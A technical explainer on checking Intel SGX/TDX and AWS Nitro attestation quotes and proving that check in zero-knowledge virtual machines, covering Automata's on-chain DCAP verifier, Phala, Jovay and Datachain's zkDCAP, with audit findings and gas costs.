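# Proving the verification of enclave attestation quotes inside zero-knowledge virtual machines

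## What a quote says, how it is checked, and what a zkVM adds

Remote attestation gives a distant party evidence of which program a computer is running. It usually relies on a secure enclave, which is a region of memory or a whole virtual machine that the processor or hypervisor shields from everything else on the computer, including the administrator's account. The platform hashes the code that goes into the enclave and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check this signed statement, called a quote, and learn which code ran without trusting the machine's owner.

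An ordinary computer checks a quote in moments, but the check becomes a burden when the party that needs the answer pays for every step of computation, as a smart contract on a blockchain does, or when an auditor faces thousands of quotes from the training of one AI model. Several systems now run the check inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that executes an ordinary program and produces a short proof that the program gave a certain output. The contract or auditor verifies that proof without handling the quote. The value of the proof depends on what the check covers.

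### Measurements and report data

Intel has two enclave technologies. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolates selected parts of an application, while Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolates a complete virtual machine, according to *Intel TDX*, a page by the attestation software company Automata. TDX reuses much of SGX's attestation scheme. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for operators of TDX machines, the component that signs TDX quotes is an SGX enclave, so one description of how quotes are checked covers both.

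While an enclave loads, the platform hashes its code and configuration to produce a measurement. In SGX the measurement is a 32-byte value called MRENCLAVE, and in TDX the main one is a 48-byte value called MRTD. Changing a single byte of the program changes the measurement completely. The measurement is useful only to a reader who knows which program produces it, which in practice means compiling published source code and comparing the result.

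In *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves*, Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn (2023) simplify an SGX quote to four parts: the enclave's measurement, a description of the platform, data that the enclave supplies, and a signature over the other three. They interpret the quote as a statement that an enclave with that measurement was running on an authentic SGX platform with those characteristics and supplied that data.

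The usefulness of attestation depends heavily on report data, a 64-byte field that the program inside the enclave can fill with anything. For example, the program can generate a key pair, keep the private key inside the enclave, and write the hash of the public key into report data. A verifier who receives the quote and the public key hashes the key and compares the two hashes. If they match, code with the measurement in the quote supplied that key's hash, and the verifier can treat any message signed with the private key as coming from that code, without a new quote for each message. Similarly, a program that evaluates a model can write the hash of the score sheet into the field, and the quote then ties that score sheet to that program. Antonino and colleagues used attestation to tie a machine-learning model to the technique and data that produced it.

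Report data can also stop someone from presenting an old quote as new. In Umbra's *TDX Attestation*, the field's 64 bytes hold a SHA-512 hash of a random number joined to keying material from the encrypted connection, so each quote works for only one connection. Intel lets the enclave's developer decide what to put in the field.

All of this depends on the measured code. If a program copies whatever its host provides into report data, the quote is still genuine, but it is not evidence of where the key or the score sheet came from. The verifier has to know what the program does with the field, which it cannot learn from a signature.

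### How a quote comes about

Intel's scheme for checking quotes, DCAP (Data Center Attestation Primitives), lets anyone check a quote with certificates and other data that Intel publishes, without asking Intel each time. The checks follow from how the machine makes the quote, which Intel (2025) describes in the manual of its SGX quote library.

An application enclave first requests a report from the processor, containing the enclave's measurement and its report data. The processor authenticates the report with a symmetric key that only enclaves on the same machine can use, so nobody elsewhere can check it. The quoting enclave, which Intel wrote and signed, therefore checks the report locally and signs it with a public-key signature, using an attestation key that it generated itself.

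The quoting enclave generates its own attestation key, so a verifier needs further evidence to trust that key. A third enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, provides that evidence by signing the quoting enclave's report with the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The PCK derives from secrets fused into the processor, and only the provisioning certification enclave can produce the private key. Intel publishes a certificate for the matching public key.

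### The DCAP check in order

The certificate chain behind every quote starts at the Intel SGX Root CA, a certificate that Intel self-signed. Intel's certificate profile (Intel, 2020) makes it valid until the end of 2049. A self-signature shows only that the signer holds the key. A quote usually carries its whole certificate chain, including the root, so a forger could include their own root with a valid chain below it. The verifier must therefore know Intel's root key beforehand and compare it with the one in the quote.

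**The platform CA and the PCK certificate.** The root key signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, which is the Platform CA for servers built from several processor packages and the Processor CA for servers with one. That authority signs the PCK certificate, which describes one machine at one patch level. The PCK certificate contains the public key, an identifier unique to the machine, a six-byte code for the hardware model called the FMSPC, the version numbers of sixteen security components, and the version number of the provisioning certification enclave.

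**The quoting enclave's report.** The verifier uses the PCK public key to check the signature on the quoting enclave's report. It then checks that the first 32 bytes of that report's report data equal the SHA-256 hash of the attestation key concatenated with optional extra data, and that the other 32 bytes are zero. The quoting enclave binds the attestation key to its report in the same way that an application binds its own key, as described in the previous section. No signature covers the attestation key directly, so a verifier that skipped the hash comparison would accept any quote that a forger signed with their own key and sent with a genuine quoting enclave report.

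The attestation key's signature covers the quote's 48-byte header and the application enclave's 384-byte report, which contains the measurement and the report data. Intel's sample SGX quote is 4,594 bytes long, most of which is the certificate chain.

**The quoting enclave's identity.** The PCK signature shows that some enclave on a genuine machine produced the report above, but not that it was Intel's quoting enclave. To check this, the verifier compares the report with the quoting enclave identity, a signed file that Intel publishes. The file contains the values that the report must match and a list of the enclave's versions by date and status.

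Two revocation lists matter when checking a quote. The root signs one, which covers the certificates it issued. The Platform CA signs the other, which names PCK certificates that Intel has revoked, for example because someone extracted a machine's keys.

The last step is to check how up to date the machine's firmware and microcode are. Intel describes the procedure in the documentation for its Provisioning Certification Service, the server from which verifiers fetch all this data. The verifier reads the FMSPC from the PCK certificate and takes the signed TCB info file for that model. The TCB, or trusted computing base, is the set of parts on which the system's security depends. The file lists TCB levels in order, each with a status. Starting from the top, the verifier compares the sixteen component versions in the certificate with the sixteen in the level. If all of the certificate's versions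 are at least as high, it compares the version of the provisioning certification enclave in the same way. The machine gets the status of the first level for which both checks pass. If no level fits, Intel treats the machine as unsupported.

In Intel's sample file, both levels require the same sixteen component versions. The upper level also requires at least version 11 of the provisioning certification enclave and has the status "UpToDate". The lower level requires at least version 5 and has the status "OutOfDate". A machine at version 10 would match only the lower level and be rated out of date, and a machine at version 4 would match neither. For TDX, the verifier compares another array of version numbers from the quote, and some versions of the TDX module need a separate look-up.

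An SGX machine cannot overstate its version numbers in this comparison. The numbers come from the PCK certificate, and the PCK differs for each patch level, so a machine can sign with a higher level's key only if it has reached that level.

### What comes out, and what the verifier still has to decide

Verifying a quote can produce results between pass and fail. Intel's library classes three failures as terminal: a bad signature, a revoked key or platform, and an unspecified error. It also has several non-terminal results, for cases where the machine may need a configuration change, the enclave's code may need to work around a known hardware weakness, or the firmware may be out of date. For TDX, Intel adds a result for virtual machines that were already running when the platform received its patch. These machines now run on patched firmware, but their secrets may have been exposed under the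 old firmware.

Intel lets the caller decide whether to accept non-terminal results. For callers who don't want to make that judgment, it defines a strict policy of using a trusted current time, rejecting expired data, and accepting only the clean pass. The library does not enforce this policy. Expired data raises a flag but does not make the function fail, and the caller supplies the date used to check for expiry, which is a serious concern when the caller also produces the proof.

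The verdict on a quote also depends on which edition of the rules the verifier uses. Intel numbers the editions with a counter, the TCB evaluation data number. After disclosing a vulnerability, Intel serves two editions side by side. The "early" edition is commonly available on the day of disclosure, and the "standard" edition, which is the default, commonly follows twelve months later. Two verifiers can therefore both follow Intel's instructions and, at the same time, judge the same quote differently, one as up to date and the other as out of date.

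The data that Intel signs for these checks (TCB info, quoting enclave identity, revocation lists and their certificates) is called collateral. Each piece has a date by which the verifier should replace it, currently 30 days after download. Intel aims to raise the required patch levels about twice a year.

These steps don't establish whether the enclave is the right one. In an older Intel walkthrough, Intel's library successfully verifies a sample enclave's quote even though the attribute flags in that quote show that the debug bit is set. A debug enclave gives its host tools to inspect it, and Intel advises that no production service should trust one. The verifier therefore has to add its own rules: which measurements or signers to accept, no debug flag, a minimum version of the enclave's software, and the expected report data. A checker that runs inside a zkVM either applies these rules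 itself or passes on the values needed to apply them.

Antonino and colleagues note that an attacker who has compromised a platform can access the keys its quoting enclave manages and use them to forge any quote in that platform's name. Such a quote passes every test above until Intel revokes the key.

### Ten signatures

Each signature in the scheme is an ECDSA signature on the P-256 elliptic curve, and verifying these signatures is a large part of the work. Intel's certificate profile and quote format specify who signs what, which determines the number of signatures, counting each once.

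| | What the verifier checks | Whose key signed it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quote header and enclave report | Attestation key | Quote |
| 2 | Quoting enclave's report | PCK | Quote |
| 3 | Root certificate | Root (self-signed) | PCK chain |
| 4 | Platform CA certificate | Root | PCK chain |
| 5 | PCK certificate | Platform CA | PCK chain |
| 6 | TCB signing certificate | Root | Collateral |
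| 7 | TCB info | TCB signing key | Collateral |
| 8 | Quoting enclave identity | TCB signing key | Collateral |
| 9 | Root revocation list | Root | Collateral |
| 10 | PCK revocation list | Platform CA | Collateral |

A plain check without shortcuts takes ten signature verifications, but an implementation may perform more or fewer. Intel delivers separate issuer chains for the TCB info, the quoting enclave identity and the PCK revocation list. A program that verifies each chain from scratch, including the root certificate, performs fifteen verifications. A program with Intel's root key built in can skip the root's self-signature and needs nine.

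The larger saving comes from verifying many quotes. Signatures 6 to 10 do not depend on the individual quote, so checking them once is enough for every machine of the same model while the collateral is valid. Quotes from the same machine may also share signature 2. According to Intel's manual, the provisioning certification enclave may certify the attestation key before the machine generates a quote, and the quote then includes that older report. Two quotes generated an hour apart on the same server may therefore differ only in signature 1, and a design that compresses thousands of quotes into one proof can check the shared signatures once.

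### The AWS document

Amazon's cloud offers a different kind of enclave, the Nitro enclave, which is an isolated virtual machine. The hypervisor beneath it issues the attestation directly, without a quoting enclave. AWS calls the equivalent of a quote an attestation document. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, the document is encoded in CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, and wrapped in a COSE_Sign1 structure, a standard envelope for a message with exactly one signature. That signature uses ECDSA on the P-384 curve, which is larger than the P-256 curve Intel uses.

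The document contains up to 32 platform configuration registers, SHA-384 hashes that serve as the measurement; the first, PCR0, covers the enclave image. It also contains the certificate for the signing key and the bundle of certificates leading up to an AWS root, which has a lifetime of 30 years. The verifier rebuilds that chain, checks that every certificate is valid on the current date, and then checks the signature on the document. Instead of Intel's single report data field, the document has three optional fields (a public key, user data and a nonce), each holding up to 1,024 bytes.

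Nitro attestation differs from Intel's in two ways that matter for everything built on top. The hypervisor writes the time of issue into the signed document, whereas an SGX quote has no time field. Nitro also has no equivalent of Intel's TCB info, because AWS handles hypervisor patching and gives the verifier no version numbers to judge. AWS even tells verifiers to disable certificate revocation list checks. The Nitro check is therefore shorter and simpler, but it relies more on AWS.

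### From a check to a proof

Proving the result of a quote check to someone else is harder than running the check, as Intel's own library shows. The library can run the check as ordinary software, but according to its manual the results then "cannot be cryptographically verified", so a third party has to trust whoever ran the check. It can also run the check inside another Intel enclave, the quote verification enclave, which returns a report over a hash of the quote, the date, the verdict and a few other values. That report is good evidence for an enclave on the same machine, but anyone else needs a further quote, which must also be checked.

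A zkVM avoids this circularity by replacing the trusted machine with a mathematical proof. The developer writes the quote checker as an ordinary program, usually in Rust, and compiles it into instructions for RISC-V, a simple, open processor design. The result is called the guest program, and a hash computed from it, the program identifier, specifies which program a proof is about.

*zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) applies a similar approach to ordinary identity certificates. Its guest program runs in SP1, Succinct's zkVM (RISC Zero is a well-known alternative). The program parses a chain of X.509 certificates, verifies every signature and validity period, and checks a signed revocation list for the user's serial number. A DCAP check performs largely the same operations. With a single-level chain and P-256 signatures, the program took 11.8 million processor cycles. A developer could instead write the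 check directly as a circuit of arithmetic constraints, but Bak faults circuit languages for lacking general-purpose programmability. A DCAP check has to parse binary certificates and a JSON file of TCB levels, which is easier to write in Rust than as a circuit.

To make a proof, the prover runs the guest program on the quote, the collateral and a date. These inputs are private only in the sense that the verifier does not automatically see them. The guest performs the checks described in the previous sections. If one fails, it can abort, and then there is no proof of a successful run. If all pass, it writes its findings to a public output called the journal ("public values" in Bak's paper). A sensible journal for a quote checker would hold the measurement, the report data, the TCB status, the date used and a fingerprint of the collateral. The developer chooses what the journal contains, and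 the choice is final. If the guest does not write the TCB evaluation data number to the journal, no reader of the proof can tell which edition of Intel's rules the verdict followed.

As the program runs, the zkVM records a trace, a table with the state of the virtual processor at every step. Each row must follow from the previous one according to the rules of RISC-V. After an addition, for example, the target register must hold the sum and the program counter must have advanced. The prover encodes the table's columns as polynomials so that even one illegal step breaks an equation between them at almost every point. It commits to the polynomials with hashes and must then open them at points it cannot predict, because the points are derived from those hashes. A few openings reveal a false table with overwhelming probability. Programs of many millions of steps do not fit into one table, so the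 prover splits the run into segments, proves them separately, and merges the proofs by proving that it has verified them.

The resulting proof is still large, commonly hundreds of kilobytes or more, which is awkward for a blockchain. The prover therefore adds a last step, the Groth16 wrap, which proves that the large proof is valid. Groth16 is a proof system whose proofs take up a few hundred bytes and can be verified with a short, fixed calculation. It requires a setup in which the participants generate secret random numbers and must destroy them, since anyone who recovered all of them could forge proofs. One setup serves every program the zkVM can run, because the wrapped statement is the same whatever the guest program does.

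### What the proof states

The verifier holds three things: the proof, a program identifier and a journal. Write *P* for the guest program with that identifier, *J* for the journal, *Q* for a quote, *C* for collateral and *t* for a date. A valid proof then establishes the following, and nothing further:

> The prover knew some *Q*, *C* and *t* for which *P*(*Q*, *C*, *t*) = *J*.

The verifier must itself check that the proof is for the expected identifier, because a guest program that ignores its inputs and writes "UpToDate" to the journal also has an identifier and yields valid proofs. If *P* has a mistake that produces a wrong answer, the proof of that answer is still valid. Since the prover picks *Q*, *C* and *t*, the statement alone does not show that the check holds at the current time.

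The word "knew" matters because soundness alone would be nearly useless for quotes. Bak gives the standard definition of soundness, which is that no cheating prover can convince a verifier of a false statement. But valid signatures exist mathematically for every message under every key, including messages nobody has signed, so the statement that a valid quote exists is true for any measurement. Proof systems of the kind that zkVMs use aim at a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that whoever produces a valid proof must possess inputs that make the program give that output. Anyone who possesses a valid quote for a given enclave got it from a genuine machine or from someone who stole or broke a key, so the proof is as good evidence as the quote itself. The guarantee holds against provers with realistic amounts of computing power and relies on the zkVM's code being correct.

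Succinctness means that the proof is short and quick to verify however long the computation was. The Groth16 verifier does the same work for ten signature checks as for ten thousand. Verification work grows only with the journal, which the verifier has to hash, so a guest program that covers thousands of quotes and lists them all in its journal loses much of the saving. The prover does far more work than a direct check would take.

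Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. This property is the purpose of the proof in Bak, where a user shows that a recognised authority issued their certificate without disclosing their name or which authority it was. Most systems that run quote checks in a zkVM have little need for it, because the measurement identifies code that the public is meant to recognise, and the quote is often public too. They use the zkVM because the proof is small, and "zero-knowledge" in their descriptions is largely an inherited name.

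One item in an Intel quote might still be worth hiding. The PCK certificate contains an identifier for the individual machine, so anyone who collects an operator's quotes can count its servers and track each one over time. A proof whose journal omits the identifier could prevent this, provided that the proof system conceals its inputs. Succinct proofs do not necessarily do so, and an operator who wants this secrecy must ensure that the zkVM and the type of proof provide it.

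## Automata's DCAP verifier: one quote checked in a contract or in a zkVM

A smart contract can check a quote without a zero-knowledge proof, but Ethereum is poorly suited to this. Ethereum charges for every step a contract takes, in a unit called gas, and for years its only cheap built-in signature check was for secp256k1, the curve that Ethereum accounts use. All ten signatures in the DCAP check use P-256, so until December 2025 a contract on Ethereum's main network had to do the P-256 arithmetic in ordinary instructions. It also had to parse binary X.509 certificates and JSON files in Solidity, the usual language for Ethereum contracts, which has no built-in support for either.

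Automata wrote the verifier that most projects now use. In *Demystifying remote attestation by taking it on-chain*, a post on the forum of the research company Flashbots, a developer tested the first version, a set of Solidity contracts, on a quote from their own SGX machine. The contracts verified the quote after small changes. Their weak point was the TCB info, Intel's list of required patch levels, which the contract's owner uploaded. No contract checked Intel's signature on it, so everyone who relied on a verdict had to trust the owner to have copied Intel's file correctly.

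In the same thread, a co-founder of Phala, which runs a network of enclave machines, doubted that Solidity was suited to verifying quotes and proposed proving the verification in a zkVM instead. zkVMs were slow, but quotes don't need checking very often.

### Phala's verifier

Phala's *Verifying TEE Onchain with RiscZero zkVM* (2024) describes a guest program that is an ordinary DCAP checker in Rust. The checker relied on *ring*, a widely used cryptography library that did not officially support RISC Zero's virtual processor, so Phala's developers patched it. RISC Zero's prover produces a STARK, a type of proof that needs no secret setup, and Phala's code then converts it to a Groth16 proof.

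RISC Zero had already deployed a Groth16 verifier on Ethereum, so Phala's contract needed only a few lines. It hashes the journal it receives and passes the hash, the proof and the program identifier to RISC Zero's contract. If the proof is valid, Phala's contract returns the journal. Phala said this used about 250,000 gas.

According to *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation*, Phala's post for developers, one proof took eight hours to generate on a 64-core server processor without a graphics card. Phala planned to generate proofs on Bonsai, RISC Zero's remote proving service.

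Phala also argued that its design needs no trust in the server that supplies the collateral. Intel's signatures do show that the files are authentic, whoever supplies them. But the published contract does not compare the prover's collateral or date with anything on the blockchain. The prover picks that date, so an integrator that ignores it could accept a verdict based on old TCB info.

### Intel's data on the blockchain

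Automata keeps a copy of the collateral in contracts, so every contract on the same network can check quotes against the same files. It calls this copy the on-chain PCCS, after the Provisioning Certification Caching Service, Intel's name for the local server that operators of enclave machines usually run to cache Intel's files.

The contracts check a file when someone uploads it. For TCB info, Automata verifies the signature against Intel's signing certificate before storing anything.

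The stored copy includes a hash of its content and its validity period. According to Automata's *Releases*, the April 2025 version also prevents an older file from replacing a newer one.

Whoever uploads the collateral pays once per file for checking Intel's signatures on it. Each quote check then verifies only five of the ten signatures, the ones that come with the quote itself.

The store needs constant upkeep because its files expire. Automata's *DCAP Services* lists a validity period of 30 days for TCB info, enclave identities and the revocation lists for individual machines, and one year for the root's revocation list. If nobody uploads a replacement in time, genuine quotes stop verifying on that network, and most verifiers return no detailed error. Automata offers a service that renews the files automatically.

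The two main versions of the store differ in who may upload. In version 1.0 anyone can, and the TCB evaluation data number, Intel's counter for editions of its rules, can only go up. This means anyone can upload the "early" edition as soon as Intel publishes it, and every contract that reads the store then moves to the stricter rules and can't go back. Version 1.1 gives each edition its own contract, so the early and standard editions can exist side by side, but users must request uploads through Automata's dashboard.

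Contracts read the store through a router, and Automata's *PCCS Router* recommends that integrators remember only the router's address. The router rejects expired files. Its owner can change which storage contracts it reads and restrict who may call it. When the owner registers a contract for an edition, the router checks only that the contract reports the right edition number. Intel's signature protects the files against a dishonest uploader, but integrators must still trust whoever holds the router owner's key.

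### Two ways in

A project's contract can call either of two functions in Automata's contract. One takes the raw quote and performs the whole check onchain. The other takes the journal, the name of the zkVM and the proof. Both use the standard edition of Intel's rules unless the caller asks for another.

Both functions also return the same six items: the quote's version, its body type, the TCB status, the hardware model code, the body itself and a list of Intel security advisories that apply to the machine. The body includes the measurement and the report data, and Automata leaves the integrator to judge these and the TCB status.

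The six items don't include the date of the check or the TCB evaluation data number, so anyone who needs them later has to recover the original transaction and the state of the store at the time.

### What the contract checks when it receives a proof

On the proof path, the contract finds the right verifier for the proof, verifies that the expected guest program produced the journal, and checks that the collateral the prover used was acceptable.

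The last job is delicate because the guest program ran on someone else's computer with that person's copy of Intel's files. The router has functions that return the hash of each stored file if the file was valid at a time the caller specifies. The natural way to use them is for the guest to write its date and the hashes of its files to the journal, and for the contract to compare those hashes with the ones in the store. A match shows that the prover used the same files as the blockchain, but a separate rule is needed to check how recent the prover's date is.

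Auditors found faults around this step. Trail of Bits' *Automata* (2025) lists thirteen issues, three of them of high severity. One allowed expired or irrelevant revocation lists, and another let a caller bypass the check of the root's revocation list. The third affected only the proof path, where RISC Zero and SP1 attestations might accept expired certificates. A contract that checks a quote directly can read the time from the current block, but a guest program has to rely on a time supplied from outside.

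In September 2025, OpenZeppelin (2025) audited contracts that the blockchain network Jovay had built on Automata's library and found that Jovay's patched copy of the router could treat a missing file as valid. Looking up a missing file returned zero for both the start and end of its validity period, so the file passed the check if the caller gave zero as the time. Automata's own code already required both dates to be non-zero, and Jovay fixed its copy.

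### Program identifiers, several zkVMs and frozen selectors

Automata's contract accepts proofs from RISC Zero and Succinct's SP1. It also has an entry for Brevis's Pico, which the documentation marks as available for local testing only. Automata's *Intel SGX/TDX DCAP* presents Pico as a gain in "proving diversity". Supporting several zkVMs keeps the service running if one of them fails, but it does not make a single proof harder to forge, since the submitter chooses the zkVM and an attacker would choose the weakest. To protect against a faulty zkVM, an integrator would have to require proofs of the same quote from two zkVMs and pay for both.

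The contract keeps a list of program identifiers for each zkVM. The identifier changes whenever Automata changes the guest program. For example, the RISC Zero identifier in the project's README began with 4052beb3 in one version and 83613a8b in a later one. Keeping several identifiers on the list gives users time to migrate, but it also means that a fix to the guest program protects integrators only once they stop accepting the old identifier.

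The short form of the call uses the latest guest program. The long form lets the caller specify a program identifier and a TCB evaluation data number. If the integrator's contract takes both arguments from whoever submits the proof, the submitter can choose among programs and rules, so it is safer for the contract to fix both values.

The zkVM that runs the guest program can also be faulty. The first four bytes of a proof, called the selector, usually indicate which version of the zkVM's circuit produced it. If a version turns out to be insecure, the zkVM's maintainers freeze its selector, and Automata's contract then rejects every proof that carries it. Integrators can query the contract to check whether a selector still works before they pay for a transaction.

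Christoph Hochrainer found a critical flaw in RISC Zero's circuit constraints, the equations that are supposed to rule out false executions. HackenProof reports that RISC Zero used its emergency stop in 2025 to disable the affected verifiers. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-52484*, the flaw affected versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2, and version 2.1 replaced them on all official routers. Contracts that called the verifier through the official router needed no change, but those that called the old verifier directly had to switch to the new one.

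Veridise (2026) notes that on RISC Zero's verifier for the Solana blockchain, the owner can disable a verifier, and so can any user who submits a valid proof that demonstrates the need. A sound proof system cannot prove a false statement, so a proof of one shows that the system has failed. Disabling the verifier only stops future proofs. An integrator that registered a machine based on a forged proof has to find and remove the entry itself.

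### What the check costs

Automata and Phala published these figures in 2024. The direct check has no proving time, and its cost does not depend on the zkVM.

| Source and date | Method | Gas | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phala, August 2024 | RISC Zero, Groth16 | about 250,000 | 8 hours on a 64-core processor |
| Automata, earlier 2024 README | Direct check | about 4 million | none |
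| Automata, earlier 2024 README | RISC Zero, Groth16 | 300,000 | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Automata, December 2024 README | Direct check | 4 to 5 million | none |
| Automata, December 2024 README | RISC Zero, Groth16 | 351,000 | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Automata, December 2024 README | SP1, Groth16 | 325,000 | under 2 minutes |
| Automata, December 2024 README | SP1, Plonk | 410,000 | under 2 minutes |

Proving time fell from hours to minutes mostly because Automata sent the work to remote services, Bonsai for RISC Zero and Succinct's prover network for SP1, while Phala used one machine. Plonk, in the last row, is another system for short proofs. It can reuse a general setup shared among projects, whereas Groth16 needs a setup made for each circuit, but Plonk uses 85,000 more gas per verification.

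At the end of 2024, verifying a quote with a zkVM proof used ten to fifteen times less gas than checking it directly in a contract. A year later, Ethereum changed how much gas the direct check uses.

Beekhuizen, Erdoğan and Alpaslan (2025), in *EIP-7951*, proposed a precompile for P-256, an operation that Ethereum's own software performs for a fixed fee so that a contract doesn't have to work through it step by step. They set the fee at 6,900 gas per signature after their benchmarks showed the operation to be significantly slower than the existing secp256k1 precompile, which costs 3,000. Several rollups, the cheaper networks that process transactions separately and settle on Ethereum, already had a similar precompile at 3,450 gas under an earlier specification, RIP-7212.

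The new specification also fixed two errors in the old one. RIP-7212 omitted a check for the point at infinity, so implementations could reach different answers. It also compared two numbers directly, although ECDSA requires comparing them modulo the size of the curve's group. The address and input format stayed the same, so a contract written for a rollup works on Ethereum without changes.

Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade added the precompile. Consensys' *Ethereum accelerated* gave 3 December 2025 as the planned date, and a later message in the *EIP-7212* discussion thread confirmed that the precompile was live on mainnet. Version 1.1 of Automata's contracts supports it.

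Automata says the precompile will lower costs but gives no figure. With the precompile, five P-256 checks now cost 5 × 6,900 = 34,500 gas. An optimised Solidity library needed about 300,000 gas per check, or about 1.5 million for five. If the direct check used such a library in December 2024, when it cost 4 to 5 million gas, it should now cost roughly 2.5 to 3.5 million.

The rest of the gas goes to parsing and to reading the stored collateral, which the precompile does not affect. Automata's figures support this. The README attributes the range of 4 to 5 million gas to the size of the collateral, and a signature check uses the same amount of gas however long the signed file is. Parser improvements in the 2025 releases may have reduced gas use further. Even so, in August 2026 the company's website still advertised proofs as a way to compress "million-gas hardware quotes".

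### When a proof still pays

A proof saves money when the gas it saves costs more than the proof does. With the 2024 figures, a proof saved between 3.6 and 4.7 million gas. If gas costs 1 gwei (a billionth of an ether) and an ether costs $3,000, that saving is worth $11 to $14 per quote, far more than a proof that costs 50 cents. At a twentieth of that gas price, the saving falls to between 54 and 70 cents, so using the proof makes little difference to the total cost.

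If the direct check uses only 2.5 million gas with the precompile, a proof saves a little over 2 million, and a 50-cent proof breaks even at a gas price of about 0.08 gwei instead of 0.05. On rollups, where gas prices are often a small fraction of that, the direct check will usually be cheaper. It also means the user doesn't have to wait several minutes or depend on a proving service.

Proofs still have an advantage where gas is expensive or where one proof covers many quotes, since the contract verifies only that proof. They also keep their advantage on blockchains without a P-256 precompile, where the gas cost of checking a quote in the contract has not fallen.

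Checking a quote in a contract or in a zkVM does not protect against a forged quote from a compromised machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers behind the TEE.fail attack forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and that it passed Automata's verification on a test network at the highest trust level.

### Jovay: check the machine once, then only its signature

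Jovay, a rollup from Ant Digital, found a cheaper option than either path for a machine that sends quotes regularly. Its enclaves process transactions and put a 32-byte commitment to the result in the quote's report data. A contract on Ethereum must verify the quote before it accepts the result.

The contract first looks up the enclave's measurements in a list of approved ones, then looks for the quote's attestation key in a cache. If the key is new, the contract calls Automata's library for a full direct check and can then store the key. If the key is already cached, the contract checks only the signature over the quote's header and body, which takes 6,900 gas with the precompile. Even with the gas for sending the quote and looking up the key, the total should be below the 325,000 gas that Automata gave for its cheapest proof in December 2024, and there is no proving delay.

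The saving comes from skipping checks whose results can change over time. Once a key is in the cache, the contract no longer checks the revocation lists or the machine's TCB status. If Intel later revokes the machine's certificate, its quotes still pass. OpenZeppelin notes the resulting assumption that the owner of Jovay's contracts will promptly delete the related keys when a TCB is revoked for security reasons.

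Deleting the cached keys was also a weak spot, because the cache could hold up to 10,000 of them. OpenZeppelin calculated that clearing a full cache would take 29 million gas, which it considered too much for one Ethereum block. It suggested smaller caches, deletion in batches or a new contract, and Jovay's developers resolved the issue. The owner also controls the list of approved measurements, so anyone who steals the owner's key can approve malicious enclave code without attacking the hardware.

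The audit also found an integration error. SGX and TDX quotes store the report data at different positions, but Jovay's contract always used the TDX position for version 4 quotes. An SGX quote could therefore pass the full check, but the contract would read its commitment from the wrong bytes. Jovay fixed this and uses only version 5 quotes in production.

Flashtestations, a Flashbots project that shows how blocks on the Unichain network were built, uses a similar shortcut with a different safeguard. A TDX machine registers once, with a full direct check by Automata's contract, and afterwards proves its identity by sending or signing transactions from the registered address. The developers planned one such message every 200 milliseconds, which is too frequent for proofs that take minutes to generate. Anyone can ask the registry to check a stored quote again and invalidate it if it no longer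 passes. However, OpenZeppelin (2026) points out that nobody is required to do so, and the registry lists the machine as valid until someone does.

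## A proof that must show its data was current: Datachain's zkDCAP

A zkVM has no clock, so the prover supplies the date as well as the collateral, and a dishonest operator can exploit this. Suppose an operator downloads Intel's files on 1 March, Intel discloses a flaw on 10 March, and the operator never installs the fix. In June the operator runs the guest program on a quote from the unpatched server, the files from 1 March and a false date of 5 March. Every signature is genuine and every file is within its validity period on 5 March, so the guest program writes "UpToDate" to the journal and the proof is valid.

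Automata protects against this by keeping a copy of Intel's files on the blockchain. Datachain, a company that builds software for connecting blockchains, designed its contract to store none of those files.

The design is part of LCP, which Datachain describes as middleware that runs light clients inside SGX enclaves. A light client follows another blockchain by checking its block headers, without replaying every transaction. Running one in a contract is expensive, partly because the contract must process data about the other chain's validators. With LCP, the enclave does that work. According to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, transactions no longer need to carry the validators' data. The contract registers the enclave's key and then checks only that key's signature on each update.

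If the contract registers a key from a machine whose enclave memory an attacker can read, the attacker can sign false reports about the other chain, such as a report of a deposit that nobody made.

zkDCAP, the program that checks the quotes, runs in RISC Zero's zkVM and accepts SGX and TDX quotes in versions 3 and 4, according to the README by Datachain's developers (datachainlab's *zkDCAP*). It builds on Automata's Rust code and follows the logic of Intel's reference library. The security firm Quantstamp audited the program as part of its integration into the LCP client, the contract that uses its results.

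### A window instead of a date

The guest program takes a quote, six pieces of collateral and a time. The collateral consists of the TCB info, the quoting enclave identity, Intel's root certificate, the certificate for the TCB signing key and two revocation lists. Each has its own validity period. The program calculates the period in which all of them are valid, which starts at the latest of the start dates and ends at the earliest of the end dates:

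> window = [max(start₁, …, startₙ), min(end₁, …, endₙ)]

The program writes this window to the journal, and the contract checks that the current block's time falls inside it. The prover cannot move either end, because Intel signed the files that contain the dates. The prover still supplies a time, but datachainlab says the program uses it only to calculate the window, so the contract's check does not depend on that time being correct.

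A window also works well when proving is slow. If the journal held a single date, someone would have to choose how many minutes or hours the contract should allow between that date and the transaction. Intel's certificates last for years and its root revocation list for one year, so in practice the 30-day files set the limits. A prover who downloads everything on the same day has about 30 days to use the proof. If one file is already 20 days old, the prover has about ten.

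The window would stop the operator in the example above, because the files from 1 March would have expired by the end of that month, but it would not stop an operator who downloads a new copy of old rules.

### Old rules with new dates

Intel serves its "early" and "standard" editions side by side, each with a new 30-day validity period. A TCB info file from the standard channel can therefore be a day old and still apply rules that Intel has since tightened. The file's dates show when Intel issued it but not which patches it requires.

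This mattered less when the editions were close together. In *Act now*, a post for the security company Fortanix, Beekman (2025) writes that valid versions of the TCB info used to be at most six weeks apart. Intel kept the outdated version valid for up to six months for the March 2024 update, and extended this to twelve months for the November 2024 update. An infrastructure provider could therefore put off security updates for a year without its customers being able to tell. Beekman says Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

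The files already contained the TCB evaluation data number, as Intel's sample from 2022 shows. Verifiers lacked a signed statement of which numbers existed, so they had nothing to compare it with. Intel began publishing a signed list in April 2025. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives the dates for three recent editions:

| TCB evaluation data number | Early channel | Standard channel |
|---|---|---|
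| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
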